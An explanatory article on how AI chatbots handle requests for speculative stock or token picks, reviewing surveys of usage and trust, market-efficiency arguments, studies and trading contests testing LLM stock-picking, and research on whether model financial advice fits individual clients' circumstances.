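# How language models should answer requests for speculative investment picks

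## What are people asking when they ask a chatbot which stock or token to buy?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer almost any question fluently and often knowledgeably. Some people ask them for a speculative pick, meaning a single stock or crypto token to buy in the hope of a large price rise, with a real chance of losing most of the money. A professional adviser who names one takes on duties to the client, while a friend who does the same takes on none. Developers, regulators and researchers have not yet settled where a chatbot falls between the two, or what a good reply from it looks like.

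Someone who asks "I have $2,000, which coin will go up most this year?" gives a sum, a deadline and a type of asset, and assumes that somebody can know the answer. They leave out nearly everything an adviser would ask about first: their other savings, their debts, when they will need the money back, and how much of it they could lose without causing problems elsewhere in their life.

Suppose two people type those words, and the chatbot can't tell from the request alone which one is asking. One has $40,000 in savings, a steady job and no debts. The other has no savings beyond the $2,000 and owes $3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest. If the coin falls by 80%, each loses $1,600. The first person can absorb that loss, but the second may miss the rent. The second could instead pay $2,000 off the card, which would save about $480 in interest over a year at no risk.

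Real requests also contain little detail. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 952 US adults write three prompts to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one about spending and one about investing. The investment prompts averaged 27 words. Even when describing their finances, where the researchers had invited any detail that might help, only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey says a person might typically ask where to invest $50 to start and $25 a month after that. Only 6% of participants mentioned liquidity, meaning money they could get at quickly, although it came up in 84% of the replies from GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model the researchers used. Many participants had reason to think about it, since around 40% had less than $10,000 in savings, according to the Stanford Graduate School of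 Business's account of the study.

These prompts are probably more detailed than what people type on a phone on their own, because the researchers told everyone to describe their situation first. Fewer than 3% of participants named a ticker, the short code under which a stock or fund trades. This is only weak evidence about how much people want picks, because the investment question was about dividing savings between stocks and safer options.

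### The investment terms

A stock is a share in the ownership of a company. Its holder has a claim on part of the company's profits, which gives investors at least something to estimate when judging whether the price is too high. A token, or "coin" in everyday speech, is a tradable unit on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some tokens are used to pay for a network or service. A memecoin is a token with no business or cash flow behind it, usually named after a joke or an internet craze, and is worth whatever the next buyer will pay. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) includes a risk warning from the trading platform telling UK crypto customers not to invest unless they are prepared to lose all the money they put in.

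An index fund holds a whole market or a broad part of it, so its return doesn't depend on any single company. This is the simplest form of diversification, which means spreading money over many investments that don't all rise and fall together. If a fund holds 500 companies in equal amounts and one goes bankrupt, an investor with $2,000 in the fund loses $4, rather than the $2,000 they would have lost by holding only that company. Diversification doesn't protect against a fall in the whole market, and it also rules out the tenfold gain that the person asking about coins has in mind.

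The usual view in finance is that the extra risk of holding one stock earns no extra return on average, so an investor who gives up that chance loses less than it seems. Choukhmane and colleagues build this view into the simulation they use to judge advice. They set the returns on single stocks and other risky assets, including crypto, so that neither can improve on the balance of risk and return that an investor already gets from a bond and a stock index fund. Anyone who believes in a particular token will reject this assumption.

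Volatility is how much a price swings, commonly measured as the standard deviation of returns over a period. Large falls are hard to reverse because a price must double to recover from a 50% fall and reach five times its low to recover from an 80% fall. Volatility is different from permanent loss, however. A broad fund can drop by a third and recover over some years, which is bearable for someone who can wait, but a memecoin may never recover once people stop buying it.

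Risk tolerance is how much risk a person says they are willing to take. Risk capacity is how much they could lose without serious harm, given their income, debts, savings and time horizon. Someone with credit-card debt may have a high risk tolerance but almost no risk capacity. A user who writes "I'm fine with risk" has described only their tolerance, and a model would need information about both.

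Surveys suggest that the risk people want to take often differs from the risk they feel they need to take or can bear. The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokers, surveyed 2,861 American investors in 2024. Only 8% were willing to take substantial risks, yet 34% felt they needed to take big risks to reach their financial goals. Among investors under 35, the figures were 15% and 62%, so a young person who asks for the coin that will rise most may be asking more because they see no other way to get ahead than because they like gambling. In Britain, earlier research for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, looked at people who had been choosing their own investments for less than three years. Only 41% thought that losing some of their money was a genuine risk, Baxter-Derrington reported in *FCA warns of risks facing new generation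 of DIY investors*, while almost two-thirds accepted that a significant loss would fundamentally affect how they lived. Much of the general public also has little capacity to absorb losses. In October 2025, 63% of US adults could have covered a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent, according to Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). The rest would have had to borrow, sell something or go without.

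### Five kinds of answer

A model can respond to the request about the $2,000 in five broad ways.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with choosing investments." |
| Bare disclaimer | "Crypto is risky and this isn't financial advice. Please speak to a professional." |
| Information only | "Nobody can reliably say which coin will rise most. Before buying any coin, check who holds most of the supply and how easily you could sell." |
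| Conditional guidance | "If you have card debt or no emergency savings, deal with that first. If you could lose the whole $2,000 without harm, a small part of it is the most to put into any one coin." |
| Named pick | "Buy Token X. It has the best chance of tripling by December." |

A refusal openly declines the request and a bare disclaimer looks like a reply, but both leave the person with nothing to use. An information-only response describes the asset or the market and would be the same for anyone who asked. With conditional guidance, the model says what would be sensible if certain facts about the person hold. It can do this even when the request leaves those facts out, or it can ask for them.

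Warnings complicate the sorting, because a model can attach one to anything. "This is not financial advice, but I'd buy Token X" is a named pick, since the name is the part that the user can act on. A list of five tokens "worth researching" is harder to place. It looks like information, but somebody who has just asked which coin to buy will most likely read it as a shortlist, and it belongs with the named picks. A qualified answer, one that states its uncertainty and its conditions, is a matter of degree and can take any of the last three forms. ("Hedged" would be the natural word, but in finance hedging means taking a position that offsets another.)

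Chatbots sometimes ask for the personal details they need to answer a question. Which?, the British consumer organisation, put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. When its researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked for a salary and three also asked about the deposit. But several replies to a request for investment tips failed to mention the risks of investing or the usual advice to hold stocks for at least five years. Chatbots may give investment tips so readily partly because, unlike a mortgage estimate, a tip doesn't require any facts about the person.

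### How many people ask

Published figures for the use of AI in financial decisions vary enormously. The FINRA Foundation's *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024) reports 5% among 1,033 US consumers. SoFi, which sells investment accounts, reports 75% in its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026), which covers only investors. Adoption grew rapidly in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap exists because they counted different people doing different things.

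The largest figure covers questions about money in general. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT such questions, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces a feature that lets users link their bank and brokerage accounts. The count is OpenAI's own and includes questions about budgeting and long-term planning as well as investments. OpenAI gives no breakdown, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many people ask which stock or coin to buy.

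The most solid US figures come from a Gallup poll of 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026. Gallup drew the sample from a panel designed to represent the population, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults using AI for financial help but few trust it* (2026). Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of the adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those, or roughly one in seven of all adults, had used AI tools for it. Use was somewhat higher among people under financial stress (21% of those who sought guidance) than among the financially comfortable (15%), which matters because the stressed group can least afford losses.

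General use is much higher in other surveys. Among the people who wrote prompts for Choukhmane and colleagues, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. They had volunteered through a website that pays people to take part in online studies, so they were probably more comfortable with chatbots than most people. In EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), 49% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries had used AI for savings or investment decisions in the previous six months.

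British surveys separate investing from other financial uses of AI. Lloyds Banking Group's 2025 survey of 5,000 UK adults (NotLtd, *Half of UK adults now use AI for financial advice, study finds*) found that 56% had used AI to help manage their money in the past year, and that 37% of those users had turned to it for investment research and recommendations (Scottish Financial News, *Over 28 million adults now using AI tools*). STRAT7's *How AI is changing financial customer behaviour* (April 2026) found that 55% of UK adults put financial questions to AI and that 40% of this group had asked for investment guidance. These figures imply that 21% of all UK adults in the first survey and 22% in the second had used AI for investment questions. STRAT7 also found that people had invested an average of £2,350 based on an AI answer, so the $2,000 in the example is a realistic sum. However, "investment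 guidance" includes questions about how pensions work as well as requests for next year's winning coin.

Only eToro's surveys of August 2025 come close to measuring how many people ask chatbots for investment picks. Of 11,000 investors in 13 countries, 19% used AI tools to choose or change their holdings, up from 13% the year before. *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (eToro, 2025) puts the share at 30% of 1,000 American investors. Everyone surveyed already held some investment, and eToro earns its money from trading. "AI tools" may also include software other than chatbots, and changing a portfolio can mean just moving money from one index fund to another. YouGov's *DIY investors* survey of June 2026 covered learning about investments rather than choosing them. It found that 14% of 854 Americans who invest without an adviser said they used AI to learn about investment products or strategies,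 including 25% of the Gen Z investors in that group.

None of these surveys isolates requests for one stock or token that will soar. Records of actual conversations avoid the vagueness of survey questions, but they don't isolate these requests either. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) classed roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, and 11% of those requests were about personal finance. That comes to some 4,000 conversations, or about 0.7% of the total. But Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do and left out questions seeking objective information. The classifier may well have missed "Which coin will go up most?" because it is phrased as a request for a forecast.

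### What they expect from the answer

Kemp reports that no more than three in ten American adults have even some confidence in AI's expertise on money matters, and 3% have a great deal. Young British investors are more trusting. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some within a year. In that group, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Around two-thirds of the less experienced investors used AI for help with investing "occasionally or regularly", which could include people who had tried it only a few times.

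Many of them overestimated their protection. The FCA found that 44% believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, although general-purpose chatbots fall outside its rules, and 32% expected access to official compensation or complaints schemes if the advice went wrong. People in this age group also tend to decide quickly. In an older FCA survey of 2,000 investors aged 18 to 40, 66% chose an investment in less than a day, and two in five regretted buying a hyped one. A chatbot's reply may be the only thing such a person reads before buying. Anthropic also found that some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

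Not knowing that AI makes mistakes explains only some of this trust. In the FCA's 2026 survey, 73% of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI tool had told them. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least about one in ten respondents held both views.

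## Can a language model know which investment will rise?

Knowing a lot about a company is different from knowing whether its share price will rise, because the price already reflects what other people know. This applies to language models even though they have read about more companies than any human analyst could. Someone who asks a chatbot for this year's best coin overlooks this difference and assumes that a well-informed adviser could name it.

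### Public information and the price

Suppose a share trades at $10, and an announcement makes it clear to everyone that the share is worth $12. Nobody who has read the announcement will sell for $10, and buyers will bid the price up to about $12, often within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot about the company the next day will learn, correctly, that the news is excellent, but would have to pay about $12 for a share worth $12. The idea that prices already reflect public information is called the efficient-market hypothesis. It allows that prices may turn out to be badly wrong, but holds that nobody can reliably use public information to predict in which direction.

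Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how well models trade on public news. Six models traded 56 large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. They saw each headline only after its publication and bought at the next opening price. The five models that traded regularly all preferred companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns. Their trades did no better than random picks from the same sector on the same day. Wang then reran two models without headlines, and again with headlines about the wrong company. Neither change measurably affected their returns.

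The main objection is that prices sometimes react slowly to news. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in research, describes work by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which ChatGPT predicted short-term stock returns from headlines. Wang found a faint version of this effect when GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated the tone of headlines. The ratings had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. Trading on them would have meant replacing 82% of the top-rated stocks every day, and trading costs of less than three cents per $100 would have wiped out the gain. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) reports a longer-lasting effect, in which good news in the *Wall Street Journal* predicts the return of the whole stock market. That might help an investor decide how much to hold in stocks, but not which stocks to pick.

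Slow reactions are more plausible for small companies and obscure tokens, which few professionals follow. Wang's results cover only large companies, so they don't rule out an advantage there. But small investments are expensive to trade, and it takes little money to move their prices. Each month, 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money. If one in 10,000 of them put $2,000 into the same company, they would spend $40 million, which could send a tiny company's price soaring but would barely affect a giant one's.

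The effect is easy to calculate for tokens. Many small tokens trade against a pool that holds dollars (or a digital equivalent) on one side and the token on the other. A common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so every purchase raises the price. If the pool holds $50,000 on the dollar side and a chatbot names the token to 25 people who each invest $2,000, they double the dollars in the pool and halve the tokens, ignoring fees. This makes the price four times as high, and the last buyer pays almost four times as much per token as the first. If the first buyer then sells, they get about $7,100 for their $2,000. Their profit comes entirely from the other 24 buyers, who can now recover only about $42,900 of their $48,000 between them unless new buyers arrive.

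A good pick is therefore worth most to someone who keeps it private. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote in a blog post that once AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

### Why most single stocks disappoint

Someone who picks a stock at random can expect a decent return on average, because stocks as a whole have done well. But a few enormous winners produce most of that average. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) calculated the lifetime returns of 29,754 US stocks between 1926 and 2025. The mean was over 30,000%, but the median was −6.9%, and only 48.2% of the stocks made money.

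Bessembinder also compared each company with Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government and among the safest investments. Shareholders gained $91 trillion more than Treasury bills would have paid them, and 46 of about 29,000 companies account for half of that. In an earlier version of the study, which ended in 2016, 89 companies accounted for half. Most companies (59.1%) left their shareholders with less than Treasury bills would have. Outside the US, 57.4% of stocks did worse than US Treasury bills between 1991 and 2020, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*.

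Lifetime returns are hard to compare because some of these stocks traded for decades and others for only a few years. But returns over ten years also look poor. Bessembinder found that the median stock gained an average of 5.8% per decade over the last four decades, or roughly half a percent a year, while the market as a whole did very well.

This lopsidedness arises partly because a stock can lose at most 100% but can gain many times that, and partly because gains and losses compound. If a stock rises by 60% one year and falls by 60% the next, its average yearly return is zero, but a $1,000 investment has become $640. Larger swings push the typical result further below the average.

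A standard simplification, the lognormal model, shows by how much. It treats the logarithm of the final price as following a bell curve, with the same volatility every year. If σ is the annual volatility and T the number of years, then:

median = mean × exp(−σ²T/2)

If $1,000 is invested for 10 years at an expected return of 8% a year, the mean outcome is $1,000 × 1.08¹⁰, or about $2,159, however volatile the investment is. In a lognormal model of prices, the median is the mean times exp(−σ²T/2), where σ is the annual volatility and T is the number of years. For a single stock with 60% volatility, σ²T/2 is 0.36 × 10 / 2 = 1.8, and exp(−1.8) is about 0.165, so the median is about $357. For a broad fund with 16% volatility, the median is about $1,900. The lognormal model also gives the chances of a loss and of the tenfold gain many people hope for.

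| $1,000 after 10 years | Fund, 16% volatility | Single stock, 60% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome | $2,159 | $2,159 |
| Median outcome | $1,900 | $357 |
| Chance of ending below $1,000 | 10% | 71% |
| Chance of ending above $10,000 | 0.05% | 4% |

The fund will almost certainly not turn $1,000 into $10,000. The single stock has about a one in 25 chance of doing so, but the investor will most likely lose more than half their money. These figures are only a guide, because real prices jump more than those in the model and companies can go bankrupt.

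Tokens have a much shorter history than stocks, and anyone can create a new one in minutes. Many memecoins are far more volatile than the stock in the example. At 100% volatility, the median outcome would be about $15, and even this assumes an average return of 8% a year, which is optimistic for an asset that earns no profits.

Even if a language model is right that a stock has a good expected return, most people who buy it on that basis could still lose money. Volatility is much easier to estimate than future returns, because investments whose prices swung widely last year usually swing a lot this year too. A model can therefore give a reasonable idea of how much someone might lose on a cryptocurrency, even though it can't predict whether the price will rise.

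### A live test on Spanish stocks

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked chatbots a question much like those ordinary people ask. Both work at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, though the paper gives their own views. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity which stocks in the IBEX 35, Spain's main index, would beat the market over the next month. Each chatbot had to score all 35 stocks from 0 to 1.

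The paper tested three ways of asking. The simple prompt told the chatbot to act as a financial manager and let it choose the method. The structured prompt specified twelve measures and their weights, including the price compared with earnings, recent price movements and the tone of the news. In the third version, a person pointed out mistakes in the structured answers and had the chatbot correct them. The paper calls this third version "chain-of-thought reasoning", although that term normally means that a model writes out its own intermediate steps.

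The researchers then calculated the return from buying the five stocks with the highest scores and shorting the five with the lowest. Shorting means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. They repeated the test with the companies' official filings from the previous month attached, and averaged the new scores with the old ones. The returns in the table are monthly and show how far the portfolios beat the index.

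| Way of asking | Return above the index | Stocks correctly classed as beating or trailing the index | Return with filings | Return with filings, leaving out DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Structured prompt | 2.2% | 57.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Structured prompt and human review | 3.0% | 57.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

With the simple question, no model's results could be distinguished from luck, and ChatGPT's picks trailed the index by 0.7% a month. With the structured prompt, Gemini and Perplexity beat the index by statistically significant margins, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not. With human review, all four models beat the index by statistically significant margins, although DeepSeek's result met only a lenient standard of significance.

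Filings helped most with the simple question. Average returns fell with the other two ways of asking, partly because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents to the end. The averages with filings also exclude Gemini, one of the stronger performers, because its free version couldn't accept attachments when the study began. For ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, filings raised the average return across all three ways of asking from 1.7% to 2.5% a month.

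Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk list 22 kinds of error that chatbots made. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, to judge the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus. Others invented a closing price or combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price. Some treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, when it usually suggests that a stock is cheap. One calculated a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct score was 0.56, and another gave every bank the same score of 0.85. Sometimes a chatbot admitted a mistake and then kept using the wrong number. These errors are hard to spot because the explanations around them read well. The researchers didn't count how often each kind occurred, but they saw fewer errors as developers updated the models.

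The researchers conclude that chatbots can beat the market with proper guidance and supervision. The evidence for this is rather weak. Ten months is a very short test, and the researchers describe no deduction for trading costs. The structured prompt also told the chatbots to favour cheap stocks with rising prices. These are two well-known investing styles that a simple formula can follow, and the researchers don't separate the return on those styles from the return on the chatbots' own judgement. Human review could also continue after the month had started, so although the reviewers used only information from before the cutoff, they may have had some idea of how prices were moving. Someone typing a question on a phone has no expert checking the answer and probably won't short five stocks, so their results would be closest to those of the simple question.

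### Trading contests between models

In live trading contests, models trade real money without human review. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its planned second season will let models search the web and think for longer, but had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

The latest completed round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks, in four contests with different instructions. Each model started each contest with $10,000. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of the money, ThinkAdvisor reports. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. It gained 12.1% across all four contests.

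In an earlier round, in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to bet on crypto prices, with leverage of up to 20 times their stake. According to Sina, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. Qwen made only 43 trades in that round, while a Qwen model made 1,418 in a single contest of the next round.

These losses partly reflect frequent trading, fees and borrowed money, none of which would affect somebody who bought one stock and kept it. The contests are also too short to separate skill from luck. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. Looking at many contests together is more informative. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11, and the median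 model made money in only two of them.

### When a model remembers the answer

Researchers can test models over much longer periods by using past prices, but the models' training data may include what happened next. Text from 2020, for example, covers the market crash that March and the recovery that followed. Test results have look-ahead bias when the model has access to information that nobody had at the time.

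Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the names of stocks and a 20-day window in 2022, but no prices or news. Its guesses about how the stocks moved correlated at 0.69 with the real moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could easily be chance.

A model can also profit in a trading test by recalling what happened rather than predicting it. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, had models trade just before companies announced their earnings. A system built on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement when it could see the company's name and the announcement came before the end of its training data. On later announcements, it lost 0.26%.

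Careless timing can also cause look-ahead bias. If a test matches news to prices by date alone, a headline published at 4:05 p.m. appears to be available before the market closes at 4:00. In Wang's data, buying on good earnings news and shorting on bad news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade with date-only matching, but lost 0.07% with the correct times.

One remedy is to hide the names and dates, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did with large Chinese stocks in *From Knowing to Doing*. In an early check, a model that could see a stock's ticker called the stock a defensive blue-chip and bought more. When they hid the ticker and supplied the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

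Ten models then traded disguised stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Klement (2026) points out in *AI cannot pick stocks* that five of them beat the index, and the best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3% against the index's 36.9%. But a portfolio can beat an index just by holding riskier stocks, or more of a type that happens to be doing well. Alpha is the return left after accounting for these effects. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best alpha from choosing stocks, at 0.2% over the whole period, and the other nine models had negative alpha. Wang found no statistically significant alpha in any of 91 runs.

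*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) also hides company names, however, and reports that models' assessments of large US stocks had real predictive power. That system combines four specialised model agents with two further layers of machine learning that turn their outputs into a portfolio. Even if it works, it is very different from a chatbot that answers a question about one stock.

### Good forecasters and market prices

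AI has become much better at forecasting world events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to both people and AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. On another set of questions, from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

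A system that does well in forecasting competitions may still not pick good stocks, because an investor has to be more accurate than the market price, not just more accurate than other forecasters. Suppose a drug company has a 70% chance of winning approval for a new medicine. A forecaster who says 70% will tend to outscore rivals who say 50% or 90%. But if the share price already reflects a 70% chance, an investor with the same forecast has no reason to buy. They would profit only if they knew something the price didn't reflect, and if the difference were large enough to cover their costs.

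A language model can make useful predictions about a company's earnings without being able to predict whether its stock will rise. ThinkAdvisor reports that in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. But when Wang had models from four developers trade ahead of 598 earnings announcements, none did reliably better than buying before every one. A stock often falls after good results because investors had expected even better ones.

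Wang's simulations used small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Their forecasting skill makes that more plausible, but other traders can use the same models and will move prices with their trades.

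## Which investments do models recommend, and do they fit the person asking?

If nobody can reliably predict which stock will rise, an adviser helps most by matching investments to a person's circumstances. A small bet on a volatile stock could be reasonable for the person with $2,000 and savings, but not for the person with $2,000 and credit-card debt. Researchers have tested whether language models take such differences into account, and some reached much more positive conclusions than others.

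### Which facts about a client affect the advice

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated profiles of 1,000 imaginary clients. Each profile included the client's age, income, savings, debts, dependants, stated risk tolerance and investment timeline. They varied these details almost independently, so older clients were no richer on average than younger ones. Among real people, these details are often correlated, which makes it hard to tell which ones an adviser is responding to.

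Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) then acted as financial advisers. For each client profile, the model had to choose from a menu of 20 products, divide all the client's money among its choices and explain why. The products were mostly funds, bonds and savings accounts. The menu also included growth stocks and cryptocurrency as general categories, but no individual company or token.

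A model's explanation can mention a client's debts even when they had no effect on the recommendation, so explanations alone don't show what drove it. Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the recommendations from the client's details. For each type of asset, they tried two kinds of surrogate and kept the one that predicted better for clients not used to fit it. When a surrogate predicts well, its weights show which details mattered.

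They summarised those weights in a measure called feature concentration:

FC = Σs²

Here s is each client feature's share of the total influence, and the shares add up to 1. With three features, if risk tolerance has a share of 0.8 and age and income have 0.1 each, FC is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. If all three have equal shares, FC is 0.33. FC would be 1 if one feature had all the influence.

FC was 0.78 for the share of money that GPT-4o put into stocks. Almost all of this came from stated risk tolerance, which had 88.2% of the influence (0.882² is about 0.78). The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock recommendations, so this result is fairly trustworthy. Ross and Lo put the weight of risk tolerance at 57–88% across most models, and income had very little weight. In GPT-5.4, influence was spread more widely across client characteristics. For example, a client's liquid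 assets had the most influence on how much it recommended keeping in cash.

The researchers also ran every model with web search, which they had to make compulsory because the models almost never searched when it was optional. With search, all four models spread the money over more products, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Ross and Lo report a similarity score, J. The table uses the formula 2J/(1 + J) to convert J to the share of money that two clients have in the same products, so the overlap figures are approximate.

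| Model | Influence of risk tolerance on share in stocks | With web search | Overlap between two clients' portfolios | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 53% | 60% |

GPT-5.4's explanations seemed more personal with web search. Two AI judges compared explanations written with and without it for 100 clients, and in 97% of comparisons they found the version with web search at least as relevant to the client. A user who reads only their own answer couldn't tell that other people were getting much the same portfolio.

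Suppose both people with $2,000 say they are happy to take big risks. A model that follows stated risk tolerance this closely will tend to recommend that they put a similar share of their money into stocks, although only one of them can afford the loss. Ross and Lo argue that this falls short of the legal standard for human advisers, who must also consider risk capacity. They add that stated tolerance is also unreliable, since people overestimate it when markets are rising and underestimate it after losses.

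A high FC isn't always a fault. GPT-4o's FC for tax-advantaged accounts was 0.70, mainly because its recommendations depended on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included a college savings plan, so a good human adviser would have done the same. Nobody knows the right FC for stocks, and Ross and Lo cite an earlier study of 32 models in which a strong response to stated risk tolerance was judged broadly appropriate. Their diversification measure is also debatable because it counts products, so a client with everything in one total-market stock fund would get the worst possible score.

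The experiment tested only one developer's models, using imaginary clients. Each model received a client's full profile in a single message, whereas real users leave out most of these facts and a chatbot can ask for them.

### Advice in response to real people's questions

Choukhmane and colleagues used the prompts from their survey to simulate 1,000 people who follow GPT-5.2's answers for life, starting at age 22 with no savings. Every year, the simulation picks a prompt by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaces its figures with the simulated person's own, and sends it to GPT-5.2. A second model converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, diversified stock funds, single stocks and other risky assets. The simulation then draws that year's pay rises, job losses and investment returns.

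The advice compared well with the survey respondents' actual behavior. A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and on average respondents held about 30% of their money in stocks. Nearly all the virtual people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. Their average share in stocks was around 65% and declined after age 45. Virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20% of the real respondents in every age group had less. Many of the virtual people also held single stocks (about 35% by retirement) or other risky assets such as crypto and gold (about 50%), but these positions averaged only 2–3% of their wealth. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

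GPT-5.2 adapted less well to individual circumstances. When a prompt mentioned financial hardship, the model lowered the recommended saving rate by about 10 percentage points, which makes sense for someone who needs cash now, but it lowered the recommended share in stocks by only about 1 point. After a job loss, it recommended cutting spending by roughly as much as income had fallen, even for people with plenty of savings. The researchers reduced this problem by writing a more detailed prompt. The answers also varied by chance. When the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so someone might get 60% one day and 67% the next.

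The way people wrote also affected the advice. Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60, or about 4%, mainly because the model recommended a smaller share in stocks. Less knowledgeable people may have good reasons to be cautious, so the lower share isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means two people in the same financial position can get different advice because one of them knows the vocabulary.

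The virtual people in the simulation can't borrow, so it doesn't show whether a model would tell someone to pay off a credit card before buying a speculative coin. It also shows only what would happen if people followed the advice exactly, which many wouldn't.

### Why another team found that AI advice adds risk

*Biased echoes*, a *PLOS One* paper by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, reached a much less favourable conclusion from four studies. In the main study, ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot answered 270 prompts from an imaginary investor with $10,000. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and wanted to take few, some or many risks. Each prompt asked for a table of investments with names, ticker symbols and amounts.

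The researchers compared the answers with a fund that tracks the world stock market. The chatbots put over 93% of the stock money into US companies, compared with 59% in the world fund. They put up to 28% into the three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the world fund. More than half of the money went into single stocks or actively managed funds, in which a manager tries to beat the market, and fees were higher than the world fund's. About 95% of the answers also carried a disclaimer, so many of them count as named picks with a warning under the earlier classification.

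The other three studies tested whether ChatGPT would do better with an extra sentence in the prompt. Asking for no management fees helped only a little, and single stocks and active funds still made up over 48% of the portfolio. Asking it to avoid poor diversification, concentrated risks and active management worked much better. The share in heavily traded stocks fell to about the level of the world fund, though 80% of the stock money still went to the US. When the investor asked for socially responsible investments, ChatGPT picked more individual stocks and active funds and invested heavily in utilities, but the portfolio's average rating for social and environmental conduct did not improve.

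The two teams disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Suppose someone with $10,000 in a bank account follows a chatbot's advice and moves $6,500 into a fund of large US companies. Choukhmane and colleagues would see an improvement because the person previously owned no stocks, while Winder and colleagues would see a concentration risk because all the stock money is in one country. Both would be right, but someone deciding whether to use a chatbot probably cares more about how following its advice compares with what they would otherwise do.

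The prompts also differed. Winder and colleagues asked for tickers, which invites a model to name companies, while the people in the other study mostly described their lives and asked how to divide their savings. GPT-5.2 is also several generations newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Winder and colleagues repeated their main test on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which put even more into the dominant sectors, but those models are now old too.

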